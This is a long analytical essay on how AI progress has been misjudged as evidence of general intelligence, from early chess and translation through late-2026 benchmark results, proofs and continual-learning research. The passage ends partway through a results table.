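In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, Mitchell (2021) credits the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel with the term "first-step fallacy" for the mistake of treating any improvement in AI as progress towards general intelligence. In the best-known illustration, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus wrote in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965) that if progress just means getting nearer to the goal, then the first man to climb a tree could claim progress towards flight to the moon.

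Early successes can mislead because researchers solve the easy parts of a problem first. Bar-Hillel (1960), in *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation*, considers a 20-word Russian sentence. Suppose a program settles the meaning of 16 words and leaves three possible renderings for each of the other four. Bar-Hillel expected those four words, which are the difficult ones, to take many times the effort of the other 16, even though the program has already reduced tens of thousands of possible translations to 3⁴ = 81.

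The AI effect is the tendency to stop counting a task as a sign of intelligence once a machine can do it. Shapiro remarks that this leaves AI "with only its failures" and gives the example of SAINT, a program that solved calculus problems at the level of first-year university students. Researchers treated SAINT as AI, but many people do not think of later, far more capable calculus software as AI.

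After a machine succeeds at a task, sceptics can reasonably decide that success is weaker evidence of general intelligence than they had thought, though enthusiasts complain that this is moving the goalposts. Suppose someone thinks that half of all generally intelligent machines could beat the world chess champion, but only one in a hundred narrow systems could. A machine's victory would then favour general intelligence by 50 to 1. If they later learn that fast calculation is enough to win, they should think narrow systems much more likely to succeed, and the victory loses most of its value as evidence. The change is unreasonable only if they have learned nothing about how the machine won.

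### Chess

In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. In 1958 he, Allen Newell and J. C. Shaw wrote that anyone who built a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellectual effort. Their own program played poorly and, according to Dreyfus, lost to a ten-year-old beginner in October 1960.

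Dreyfus blamed the number of possible continuations, which grows exponentially as a player looks further ahead. Newell, Shaw and Simon had estimated that people consider fewer than 100 positions before a move. Dreyfus argued that human players first sense where something interesting is happening on the board and then calculate, whereas a computer can only calculate. In 1979 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter predicted that no program that could only play chess would beat everyone at it. Davis recalls in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach* that Hofstadter thought a program that could beat everyone would have general intelligence and might say it was bored with chess and would rather discuss poetry.

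In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, thirty years later than Herbert Simon had predicted. It could examine about 200 million positions a second, but speed alone would not have been enough. A typical position allows about 35 moves, so looking six moves ahead for each player means examining 35¹² positions, or about 3 × 10¹⁸. At Deep Blue's speed that would take more than 500 years. But a program can abandon a move as soon as it finds a reply that makes the move worse than one it has already examined. If it always happens to try the best moves first, it needs to examine only about 2 × 35⁶ positions. That would take Deep Blue about 18 seconds, and the program would choose an equally good move.

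Deep Blue's skill at chess did not extend to other tasks, or even to talking about chess. Davis, writing after an earlier version lost to Kasparov in 1996, notes that it could not answer the question "What is checkmate?" In Longreads' *The Man Who Would Teach Machines to Think*, Hofstadter objects that Deep Blue's play reveals nothing about how people play. That is true, but its victory did show that a machine can play chess well with little judgement if it calculates fast enough. People need more judgement because they calculate slowly.

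### Machine translation

Translation also began with easy successes. In 1954 researchers at Georgetown University and IBM demonstrated a program that turned selected Russian sentences into readable English. Bar-Hillel (1960), in *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages*, recalls that many researchers felt a working system was "just around the corner". He thought they were wrong, and gave an example in which a boy called John finds his toy box: "The box was in the pen." Here "pen" means a playpen, not something to write with. Bar-Hillel's argument has four steps:

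1. To choose the right meaning, a translator must know that a toy box fits inside a playpen but not inside a writing pen.
2. Other sentences depend on other facts, so a translation machine would need a universal encyclopedia.
3. No encyclopedia could list everything people know, because they constantly infer new facts. Anyone who knows that a room contains eight chairs also knows that it contains more than five and fewer than nine.
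4. Nobody has a serious proposal for making a machine draw such inferences as people do.

He concluded that no "existing or imaginable program" could choose the right meaning of "pen", and that fully automatic, high-quality translation was unattainable. The first three steps of his argument are plausible, but the fourth describes the state of research in 1960, so it can't support a conclusion about every imaginable program.

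For a while the evidence seemed to support him. In 1966 a committee called ALPAC reported on machine translation to the US government. The National Academies' *The Present State of Machine Translation*, a chapter of its report, reproduces the output of four systems. One translated the cells of different tissues as "cages of different fabrics", and another translated guinea pigs as "maritime piglets". Readers of unedited machine translations of physics papers took 21% longer than readers of human translations, and their comprehension was 29% lower.

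ALPAC found no prospect of successful machine translation in the near future, but did not call it impossible. It quoted Victor Yngve of MIT, who was convinced that fully automatic translation would one day be feasible. The public nevertheless concluded that the project was hopeless, and Hutchins (1996) writes in *ALPAC* that the report ended substantial American funding for about twenty years.

Progress resumed when researchers relied less on hand-written rules and had programs learn from large collections of existing translations. Neural networks later improved the results greatly, and general language models can now translate along with many other tasks. Nobody had to write Bar-Hillel's encyclopedia, because the models learn from enormous amounts of text that reflects what its writers knew, including how big boxes and playpens are.

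Neural networks also avoid a difficulty that Dreyfus thought digital computers could not overcome. A word's meaning depends on the words around it, whose meanings are equally uncertain. Dreyfus argued that a digital computer, which needs everything to be exact, would have to settle the meanings of all the other words before it could settle any one. He therefore classed translation among the tasks that were "totally intractable" for digital computers. A neural network running on a digital computer represents each word as a list of numbers and adjusts the list in many small stages, using the other words each time. A word can thus remain partly ambiguous until the rest of the sentence makes it clear.

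Bar-Hillel was right that good translation takes knowledge of the world, so it is better evidence of broad ability than chess. But it is still weak evidence, because the specialised translation networks of the late 2010s were useful to millions of people and could do almost nothing else. Bar-Hillel also gave a warning that still applies to language models: smooth but occasionally wrong translations are more dangerous than clumsy ones, because readers have little reason to suspect a mistake.

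### Common sense

Knowing that a box won't fit inside a writing pen is common sense, the everyday knowledge that people rarely state. The expert systems of the 1980s, which applied rules supplied by specialists, failed partly because they lacked it. Mitchell explains that these systems often failed in new situations because the specialists relied on common sense they never put into the rules.

In 1984 the computer scientist Douglas Lenat started a project called Cyc to write this knowledge down. Over several decades, his team entered millions of facts and rules in a logical language, so that a program could draw conclusions from them. Lenat hoped Cyc would eventually contain enough knowledge to learn the rest by reading. It had some commercial uses but never acquired anything like a person's common sense.

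Hector Levesque proposed Winograd schemas as a test of machine intelligence, meant to measure common sense. A Winograd schema, named after the computer scientist Terry Winograd, is a sentence with an ambiguous pronoun, such as "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big." The program must say what "it" refers to. Changing "big" to "small" changes the answer from the trophy to the suitcase, although the grammar stays the same. Levesque expected that a program would need real knowledge to answer correctly. In a 2016 contest, the best program did only a little better than guessing. About three years later, language models were answering roughly nine in ten correctly.

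Some of this success came from shortcuts. Certain schemas contained word associations that revealed the answer, and models did worse on a new collection designed to exclude them. Later models improved on that collection too, so shortcuts were not the whole explanation. The test was therefore easier than Levesque had thought, as chess had been easier than Hofstadter thought. As late as 2021, Mitchell wrote that no one knew how to give machines common sense. Language models now answer a very wide range of everyday questions without anyone having written down the answers for them, which was the approach Lenat's team had tried.

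### Two opposite errors

Hofstadter and the three chess programmers treated a narrow task as a test of general intelligence. Bar-Hillel and Dreyfus recognised this error in other people's work but made the opposite one. They correctly saw that the methods of their time would not produce good translations, and concluded that no program ever would. According to *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (Papert, 1968), Dreyfus even argued that a computer-controlled arm could not reasonably be expected to move fast enough to play ping-pong.

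A long failure is stronger evidence of a barrier if people have tried many methods with enough data and computing power. By 1966, translation researchers had spent little more than a decade on the problem, mostly using dictionaries and hand-written rules. They had too little data, and their computers were far too slow for the methods that eventually worked.

Hofstadter has since changed his mind about the speed of AI progress, which he says "has caught me off guard" in an interview quoted in *Douglas Hoftstadter concerned about AI xrisk*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. He had expected a chess-champion program to be able to do more than it could, and he had thought machines would take longer to hold conversations.

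### Mitchell's four fallacies

Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, attributes repeated overconfidence about AI to four mistaken assumptions:

1. Narrow intelligence is on a continuum with general intelligence.
2. What is easy for people is easy for machines, and what is hard for people is hard for machines.
3. Words such as "read" and "understand" mean the same for programs as they do for people.
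4. Intelligence is all in the brain.

Mitchell wrote this before any single model could do most of what language models do now, and the four have not aged equally well.

The fourth is the most doubtful. Mitchell cites evidence that human thought depends closely on the body and the emotions, and infers that a purely rational intelligence without them may be impossible. An online critique, *Review of "Why AI is Harder Than We Think"*, calls this the weakest part of the paper and replies that if the body contributes to thinking, a machine might just need somewhat more computing power. That reply partly misses the point, because Mitchell is concerned with the kind of experience a body provides, not the amount of computation. A commenter on the critique makes a better case for bodies, which is that a child can learn about cause and effect by pushing a block and seeing what happens. But the critique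 is right that facts about people don't establish what every intelligent system needs. *Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems* (2021), a report on a workshop where Mitchell spoke, cautions that it would also be hasty to dismiss such features as human quirks. Language models write programs and prove theorems without bodies, so a lot of intellectual work evidently doesn't require one, though physical skills may.

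It is still a mistake to assume that tasks are as easy or hard for machines as they are for people. Machines often struggle with things people do without thinking, a pattern known as Moravec's paradox, so a model that proves theorems may fail at something a child can do. The critique accepts this but says AI researchers already know it. What machines can't do also changes over time. Mitchell placed conversation among the hardest challenges for machines, and within two years chatbots were conversing fluently with millions of people.

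Mitchell's warning about misleading words still applies. It comes from the computer scientist Drew McDermott, who complained in 1976 that programmers were naming parts of their programs "UNDERSTAND". He suggested calling such a part "G0034" and seeing whether anyone still believed that it understood. Benchmark names can mislead in the same way. When programs outscored people on tests of "reading comprehension", headlines announced that computers were becoming better readers than humans, though some of the programs had relied on shortcuts. According to the critique, researchers can use such words harmlessly among themselves, and the remedy is better journalism. Mitchell argues, however, that the words influence experts too. A model that succeeds at many different tasks is less likely to have succeeded only through shortcuts, but each test still measures less than its name suggests.

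The assumption of a continuum needs the most revision. One of Mitchell's examples of the first-step fallacy is a description of GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, as a "step toward general intelligence". The critique objected that GPT-3, unlike a chess program, was already somewhat general. It added that even methods for narrow tasks can be extended to other tasks, as when Google DeepMind moved quickly from AlphaGo, which played only Go, to MuZero, which learned several board games and many video games. Later language models have supported the objection about GPT-3, because they use the same basic approach and can do far more kinds of work. GPT-3 was therefore a step towards broader ability in a way that the chess computer Deep Blue was not.

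Breadth is good evidence of general intelligence only if the tasks differ enough. Passing a hundred written exams is weaker evidence if the same few abilities are enough to pass them all. Dreyfus asked in 1965 whether AI researchers were moving along a continuum or facing a gap like the one between a treetop and the moon. When one model performs many tasks, there is evidently no such gap between those tasks, but there could still be one between them and very different work, such as running a project for a year or repairing a car.

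## How general AI systems were by late 2026

By late 2026 a single AI model could write software, prove theorems and hold a conversation, a far wider range of tasks than any chess computer or translation program could do. Whether that makes it generally intelligent depends partly on how well it handles tasks unlike those in its training and partly on how reliably it does things that people find easy, and evaluators have built tests for both.

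### Learning an unfamiliar game

ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of small games that come without instructions. ARC Prize, the organisation that runs it, counts a system as AGI only if it can learn everything people can learn, with no more effort than they need. The games therefore measure how much experience a player needs to learn. Two earlier versions of the test used static puzzles, in which the solver worked out a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and applied it to a new grid.

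One of the games described in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* is a maze with guards and moving patrols. A player goes through it roughly like this:

1. The screen shows a grid of coloured cells. The player has a few controls, but no rules and no stated goal.
2. The player tries a control and looks at what changes. If one shape moves and certain cells stop it, the picture is probably a maze.
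3. The player guesses what completes a level, with very little feedback until a level ends.
4. The player plans a route to the suspected goal and follows it, revising the guess if something unexpected happens.
5. Guards and patrols complicate the maze, so the player has to work out rules for fighting and predict where the patrols will go.

The score depends on whether the player finishes and how many actions they use. To get a human baseline, ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and took the median number of actions among those who completed each level. Astra used fewer actions than the human median on 96% of levels, and about half as many per level on average. ARC Prize had expected that models might solve the games but would need much more exploration than people, and it now accepts that this was wrong for Astra.

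That is strong evidence against the view that AI models can only repeat what they have seen. But it comes from a narrow setting, games that have fixed rules and definite endings and wait for the player to move. ARC Prize said before the result that a perfect score would not prove that a system is AGI, and it does not claim that Astra is.

### Whether 62.7% or 99.9% measures the model

ARC Prize ran Astra with two harnesses. A harness is the software that connects a model to a test. In the standard harness, the model loses its private reasoning after each request and keeps only the notes it has written. One of Astra's notes, "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west", recorded that on turn 5 it was at position (24,20), carrying nothing and facing west. The other harness, the Provider Adapter, keeps the private reasoning between requests and condenses the conversation when it grows too long.

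| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Reasoning kept between requests |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The harness made more difference than the amount of reasoning. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 34 points higher in the adapter with no extra reasoning than in the standard harness with maximum reasoning. It also criticises a widely repeated comparison between Astra's 99.9% and the 7.8% scored by GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, because Sol had used the standard harness.

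The harness explains only part of the improvement, however. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) argued that the official set-up had held Sol back. In one game, no leading model had got past the first level, but Sol solved all six levels once it could keep its reasoning. Tripling 7.8% would give only about 23%, so Astra must also be much better at the games than Sol.

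Both figures depend on the software around the model, so neither measures the model on its own. The standard harness is fairer for comparing companies because it gives every model the same minimal help. ARC Prize also thinks a future AGI should be able to succeed with the standard harness. But 99.9% is the better figure for deciding whether a machine can match people at these games, because the human testers also remembered their thoughts from one move to the next. The lower figure shows only that Astra did much worse when it had to choose what to write down for later than when its memory was intact.

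Other companies soon caught up. By 20 November, ARC Prize's leaderboard showed GPT-6.2 at 100%, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.1% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.7%. It also listed GPT-6 at 99.95%, close to Astra's result in the adapter, so these scores probably do not come from the standard harness. Several smaller or openly available models did very badly. Inkling 2 Small, from the company Thinking Machines, solved 81.7% of the static puzzles in ARC-AGI-2 but scored 2.6% on the games. Unless the harness accounts for most of that gap, skill at finding a rule in a few examples does not guarantee skill at exploring.

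Astra's best run was also expensive, at about $19,000. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 for each game they attempted, before bonuses, so the same money would have paid for nearly 1,500 human attempts. A machine this expensive could still count as human-level, but its price limits how widely people can use it.

### Research mathematics and office work

Scores on other benchmarks varied much more. According to figures that OpenAI reported in September and the AGI Society collected, Astra scored 97.6% on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems that take specialists a long time to solve. It scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, in which a model operates a computer through the screen as an office worker would, and only 41.4% on AutomationBench, which tests how well a model automates business workflows.

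For most people, the order of difficulty would be reversed. Few office workers could solve even one Tier 4 problem, but many spend the day moving information between programs.

Length probably explains part of the difference. OpenAI reports that Astra took roughly 40 minutes for each OSWorld task, down from about 75 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 65.7%. A long task gives a model many chances to go wrong. If a model gets each step right 99% of the time and doesn't notice its mistakes, it will complete a 100-step task only about 37% of the time. A model can also make mistakes in a long calculation, but FrontierMath judges only the final answer, and the model can try several approaches before giving one.

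Astra's score of 41.4% can't be compared with an office worker's ability without the scores of people who do such work for a living, because a low score can mean either a weak model or a hard test. The figures also predate GPT-6.2, which OpenAI released in November. Even so, they show that a model near the top of one scale can be far from the top of another, which is a reason not to judge generality by mathematics alone.

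### Easy questions and repeated attempts

Toby Walsh had predicted that Astra would fail at some things that are trivial for a child. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026), a benchmark that Google researchers published in November, was an attempt to collect such things. It has 544 questions that most people can answer in about a minute. One is how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a photograph have no steam rising from them. Another is what colour the third letter of each word in a neon sign is.

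The researchers kept a question only if at least one of a small group of leading models failed it in four tries. They arranged the questions in 136 families of four. The questions in each family test the same skill with slightly different details. They then gave 18 models every question six times and calculated two main scores. The ordinary score is the chance of answering correctly on a single try. The stricter score is the chance that a model gets all 16 answers right when it tries each of a family's four questions four times.

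The five best models scored 96% to 98% on a single try but averaged 86% on the stricter measure, which counted a question only if all 16 answers to it were right. GPT-6.2 Astra did best, with 97.8% and 92.4%. If its mistakes had fallen at random, it would have scored only about 70% on the stricter measure. It did better because its mistakes were concentrated on a few questions that it nearly always got wrong. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model nearly always got wrong and half from questions that it answered correctly on some tries but not others.

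People are not perfectly consistent either. On the questions that Kelly and colleagues kept, one person working with pen and paper was right 90.8% of the time. That figure overstates people's accuracy, because the researchers had discarded every question that fewer than three of four people solved. Someone with a 90.8% chance on each question would get four different questions right about 68% of the time, answering each once. Nobody gave people the full test of 16 answers, so the best models' 86% is no evidence that they are less reliable than people overall.

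People did worst on mathematical and verbal questions and best on visual ones, while models did the opposite. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the models' wrong answers, mostly misjudged positions and miscounted objects. Extra reasoning helped little on visual tasks, because thinking longer does not help a model that has misread the picture. When the researchers reduced the reasoning effort of Gemini 4 Carbon from high to low, its strict score fell from 97.5% to 55.1% on mathematical tasks, but only from 69.9% to 66.8% on visual ones.

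Even so, GPT-6.2 Astra was fully consistent on about 90% of the visual families. Walsh was right that such failures exist, but at least for this model they look more like scattered weaknesses than the lack of a whole kind of thinking. The earlier models did worse, and the weakest of the 18 was fully consistent on only 4% of visual families.

About 8% of the wrong answers had a different cause. When a well-known riddle was given with one crucial detail changed, models often gave the textbook answer to the original. We would expect this mistake from a system that sometimes recalls an answer instead of working it out, and it is the main reason to distrust benchmarks whose questions are public.

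### Contamination and faulty tests

A benchmark is contaminated when its questions or answers appear in a model's training data. A student who has seen the exam paper may get full marks without knowing the subject, and a model trained on much of the internet may likewise have seen many benchmark questions or answers. Landgrebe and Smith reject benchmark scores as evidence of general ability on these grounds.

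One of their examples is SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which models fix bugs in real software and automated tests check the fixes. Top models had reached about 80%. In February 2026, OpenAI announced that it would stop reporting results on the benchmark. Its staff had audited 138 problems that a strong model had not solved consistently, and found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them. They also found that models from several companies could reproduce some of the official solutions from memory.

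The 59.4% applies only to the problems the auditors chose, which a good model kept failing and so were especially likely to be faulty. It amounts to about 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems, or 16%. Some of the tests rejected repairs that worked, which would tend to make models look worse than they are, while memorised solutions make them look better. The audit therefore shows that the score was unreliable, but not that models' programming ability was an illusion.

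A replacement, SWE-bench Pro, includes software that is not publicly available. Leading models scored about 23% on it at first, against more than 70% for comparable models on the older test. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that the new tasks were longer and harder, so contamination can explain only some of the difference. They also cite a review of 55 studies that found no consistently reliable method for detecting contamination. These findings are a good reason to doubt high scores on public tests, but not to assume that every high score is false.

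Wrong answer keys cause similar confusion. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) examined 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert-level questions, and found that 16 of the official answers were wrong or physically impossible. A perfect physicist would score about 84% on these questions, and a model that scored much higher would probably have learned the errors. The AGI Society also lists Astra's score of 57.2% on the whole exam, which is hard to interpret without knowing how common such errors are in the other questions.

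Test designers can reduce the problem by keeping questions secret. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), ARC Prize reports top scores only on tasks it does not publish. Kelly and colleagues wrote their questions from scratch and released only about a fifth of them. These precautions are imperfect, because a company may see the questions when an evaluator sends them to its model, and developers can still train on similar puzzles. But people also prepare for exams by practising similar questions, which is different from seeing the answers beforehand.

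Open mathematical problems avoid the difficulty. Their answers can't be in the training data because nobody has solved them, and when a computer has checked the proof, graders don't need an answer key that might be wrong. AI systems solved many such problems in 2026. The first fairly well-known one was the Erdős unit distance conjecture in geometry, which an OpenAI model resolved in May, as Williams (2026) recounts in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*.

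### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics. Bernhard Riemann proposed it in 1859, and it implies very precise estimates of the number of primes up to any given size. Williams reports that the proof is 17 million lines long and written in the Lean language, probably more Lean than people have ever written.

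Independent mathematicians confirmed the proof the next day. They had to establish that the formal statement matched the real hypothesis, that the code ran and proved that statement, and that it did not exploit a fault in Lean itself (Torres 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*). These checks don't explain why the proof works. Kevin Buzzard, a leading expert on Lean, commented that "we don't even know why the theorem is true" (quoted in McBurnett 2026, *After the heroes*).

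It is harder to tell how much of the achievement was Claude's. Mowshowitz (2026) reproduces Alpöge's own account in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. Alpöge wrote that he had directed their joint work towards combining two ideas, one of them already new, that worked together in a simplified problem. He then found the right setting for trying the same combination on the real problem. From there, he wrote, Claude "far outpaced me", making dozens of suggestions that astonished him. One was about how many times to repeat a step called a theta lift. He needed this step to replace a tool that exists in an easier version of the problem but not for whole numbers.

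Alpöge's guidance seems to have mattered. In August, Anthropic reported that Claude could not prove the hypothesis when asked, although it found a related result along the way. By November, Alpöge had spent months on the work, but the model may have improved too, so it is impossible to say how much of the difference was due to him. In Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, Konstantin Kakaes judges that this proof, unlike other recent AI results, seems to have required the expertise of the person guiding it.

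The psychologist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, argues in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* (2026) that if AGI had arrived, nobody would have needed a mathematician to guide the process. He adds that Claude relied on Lean and on mathlib, a library of more than two million lines of formal mathematics, and that medicine and business have nothing comparable. He likens the proof to Deep Blue's victory at chess, an impressive result that did not lead to much else.

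His point about checking is good, because a computer can check a model's proof immediately, whereas a doctor may wait years to learn whether a treatment was wise. The argument from human guidance is weaker. Mathematicians often work together, and needing a brilliant colleague to prove the Riemann hypothesis does not put anyone below human level. Deep Blue is also a poor comparison, because Claude models can prove theorems, write prose, repair software and learn ARC Prize's games. Yates (2026) goes to the other extreme in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*. He expects people to remember the proof as the moment AI overtook humans in arguably the hardest kind of mental work. That may be true of mathematics, but excellence in one field is weak evidence of ability in others.

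Other proofs are better evidence of what models can do with little help. Torres notes that OpenAI released 377 results in October, most of which came from a single prompt. OpenAI used about 10,000 copies of a model at once to solve the Navier–Stokes problem. Shepherd (2026) reports in *Revisiting my master's thesis with AI* that they reached a solution in 88 hours and spent 17 more writing it in Lean and checking it. People still chose the problem and organised the search. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster has asked whether OpenAI's work drew on private sessions that he and Alpöge had with its software. If it did, unpublished human ideas could have entered the proof, so the reply about open problems is safest where no one else was close to a solution.

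Claude's proof contains much that earlier mathematicians discovered, but so do proofs by people. Ben Goertzel, an early AGI researcher, told Musser in September that Astra still lacked a creative spark. He was speaking of a different model, and before the Riemann proof, but Alpöge's account makes it hard to argue that AI models in general contribute nothing original.

### The Marcus-Brundage tasks

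At the end of 2024 Marcus and Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, made a bet on ten tasks that AI might be able to do by the end of 2027. According to the AGI Society, they treated success at eight or more as strong evidence of generality. In shortened form, the tasks are:

1. Follow a new film and explain its plot and characters.
2. Do the same for a new novel.
3. Write short, engaging biographies without inventing facts.
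4. Learn almost any new video game within hours and solve original puzzles in it.
5. Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases.
6. Write more than 10,000 lines of faultless code from a non-expert's description.
7. Write books good enough for a Pulitzer Prize, with little or no help.
8. Write screenplays good enough for an Oscar, with little or no help.
9. Make scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize, with little or no help.
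10. Turn any written mathematical proof into a form that a computer can check.

The last task has the strongest case for success, because models have put new and very long proofs into Lean. But the task covers any proof in the literature, including badly written ones. ARC-AGI-3 is close to the task about video games, but its games are simple and turn-based, and "almost any" game would include fast ones with realistic graphics. The Navier–Stokes result is the best candidate for a prize-worthy discovery made with little help. Whether it counts depends on whether the judges accept a mathematical result and how much help they consider little.

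The evidence on the other seven is thinner. SWE-bench tests whether models can repair faults in existing software, which is different from writing a large program that needs no repairs. Landgrebe and Smith themselves say that language models are very effective at programming if people review the output carefully, but a non-expert could not do that review. Average scores can't show whether models can do the tasks about biographies and legal briefs, because a single invented case is enough to spoil a brief. The mistakes in Humanity's First Exam are a reason to doubt that models would follow every film correctly, but they aren't evidence about novels. No result discussed here comes close to showing that a model can write a prize-winning book or screenplay on its own.

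On this record, AI has not demonstrated eight of the ten tasks. Nobody has shown that it fails at several of them either, because they have not had a proper trial. A panel could test the tasks about films and novels in an afternoon, using works released that week.

The bet is also stricter than requiring a machine to match people across nearly all cognitive tasks. Almost everyone would fail the three tasks that require prize-winning work, so an ordinary person could complete at most seven and would not pass. A machine could therefore lose the bet for Brundage and still be human-level. The bet is less strict in another way, because someone could credit "AI" with whatever any system has done. The AGI Society warns against this: an unreleased model produced the Navier–Stokes proof, so the proof does not count as something Astra can do. Claude's part in the Riemann proof does not count towards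 Astra either.

An older proposal for testing general intelligence, the computer scientist Nils Nilsson's employment test, would require a machine to do the jobs that people do for pay. It would test more directly than any puzzle whether a firm could put a machine into any desk job. Astra's most relevant scores are probably those on OSWorld 2.0 and AutomationBench, but both consist of separate tasks, while an employee has to stay useful from one month to the next.

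## Abilities that current methods are said to lack

Many arguments against human-level AI rest on the claim that people have some ability that current methods can't produce. Sceptics often give the example of learning on the job, which is part of how employees stay useful. The research group AI Impacts listed the best-known arguments of this kind in *Evidence against current methods leading to human level artificial intelligence*, compiled in about 2019. By "current methods" it meant techniques that need no fundamentally new idea, so even a sound argument on the list would not rule out every method.

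Two entries are about learning in general. One is that intelligence depends on innate knowledge that developers can't build in, and the other is that current methods need more data than anyone can collect. Other entries are about particular abilities, such as building causal models, following abstract rules, handling nested structure, carrying lessons over to new tasks, and using common sense. AI Impacts also included problems that had gone unsolved for decades, such as answering open-ended questions and manipulating objects with a robot arm.

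Models now have many of the abilities on the list. Chatbots answer open-ended questions, and common sense became much less of an obstacle once models learned from enough text. Models also write long computer-checked proofs, which require both abstract rules and nested structure, because the checker rejects a proof that misapplies a single rule. The argument about causal models is also weaker than it was. A system that only watches may be unable to tell causes from coincidences, but one that can act can run experiments, which is how Astra worked out the rules of ARC-AGI-3's games. Three claims remain credible: that models can't keep learning, that they need too much data, and that they lack physical skill.

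### Forgetting and loss of plasticity

Continual learning is the ability to keep learning from experience after training without losing earlier skills. A language model stores its knowledge in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and developers normally freeze these before release. Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (learning from rewards), considers this a fatal weakness. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Richard Sutton* reports his view that language models are a dead end. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a 2026 interview with him and his former student, Sutton asked how anyone could claim PhD-level expertise for something that no longer learns.

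Developers freeze the weights partly because further training can damage a network. Suppose a network has learned to tell cats from houses, and its developers now train it only on stop signs and school buses. After each picture, the training procedure adjusts the weights to reduce the error on that picture. It does nothing to protect the weights used to recognise cats, many of which are the same ones, so the network may soon do badly at its first task. Researchers described this problem, called catastrophic forgetting, in 1989. Mixing old pictures with the new ones reduces it, but developers then have to store the old pictures and keep training on them.

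A network can also lose plasticity, becoming worse at learning new things after long training. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this with ImageNet photographs in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*. They trained a network to tell apart one pair of categories after another, such as cats and houses, using 1,000 categories that gave about half a million possible pairs. The tasks did not get harder, so a falling score would mean the network was losing its ability to learn. It got up to 88% right on early tasks. By the 2,000th task it did little better than a much simpler linear network, and with some settings it did worse.

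Their remedy, continual backpropagation, makes one change to ordinary backpropagation, which adjusts each weight according to how much it contributed to an error. Training starts from random weights, which give the network varied units to build on, but during long training many units become inactive or duplicate one another. Continual backpropagation resets a tiny share of the little-used units to random values at each step. With this change, the networks kept learning new tasks without lasting decline. An older technique that penalises large weights also worked on the photographs. Loss of plasticity therefore comes from certain training procedures, not from neural networks in general.

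Sutton told Sequoia Capital that catastrophic forgetting is "totally curable" too. His cure gives each weight its own step size, so that most weights hardly change when a new example arrives. He may be right, but the 2024 experiments are not evidence that forgetting can be cured. Dohare and colleagues kept training on old categories as they added new ones, because they wanted to measure plasticity rather than forgetting. They also considered a systematic study of large language models too expensive. Javed adds that developers could not apply the cure to an existing model and would have to train a new one.

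### The big world hypothesis

Sutton and Javed also have a general argument that capable systems must keep learning, which they call the big world hypothesis. It runs roughly as follows:

1. The world is far more complex than any agent in it, if only because it contains many other agents.
2. An agent can therefore hold only a rough approximation of the world.
3. The most useful approximation depends on which part of the world the agent is dealing with, and this changes.
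4. So an agent that stops learning will do worse than one that continues.

Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*, put this into mathematical form. They treat the agent as a small program running inside a larger computation, so the agent always has less capacity than its surroundings, however large it grows. In this setting, an agent that stops learning falls short of the best it could do. This result depends on the agent's goal, "interactivity", and is unsurprising because interactivity measures how well the agent keeps adapting its behaviour by learning new predictions.

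A system could also fall short of the best possible performance without falling below human level, since people get by with rough and outdated pictures of the world too. The hypothesis requires only that something in the system changes, which could be its notes rather than its weights. Javed accepts that new text changes a model's state, but he thinks some learning has to go deeper. He describes people who lose the sense of where their limbs are and at first cannot walk. Over two or three years they learn to walk again by looking at their feet, and no written instructions could replace that practice.

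### How well the substitutes work

AI companies have substitutes for continual learning. A model can keep a long record of earlier work in its context (the text it can process at once) or write notes for later. The company can also retrain the model from time to time. Javed gives the example of the programming tool Cursor, whose makers update some models with data pooled from many users. Training on a large batch of data damages old knowledge less than training on a single example, but it doesn't teach the model one customer's habits.

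Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, tested long context and several kinds of stored notes on six tasks. In one, a system answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database with obscure table names, where some prices are in cents and others in dollars. A system that remembers these quirks needs fewer searches to answer later questions. Halfway through, the database changes, and some of what the system has learned becomes wrong. The researchers ran each system with and without its memory of earlier questions and calculated

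gain = (score with memory − score without) / (maximum score − score without)

A system that scored 40 out of 100 without memory and 55 with it would have a gain of 15/60, or 25%.

| Model | Form of memory | Gain | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Whole history in context | 25.4% | $30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Its own notes | 18.2% | $32 |
| GPT-5.4 | Whole history in context | 20.1% | $18 |
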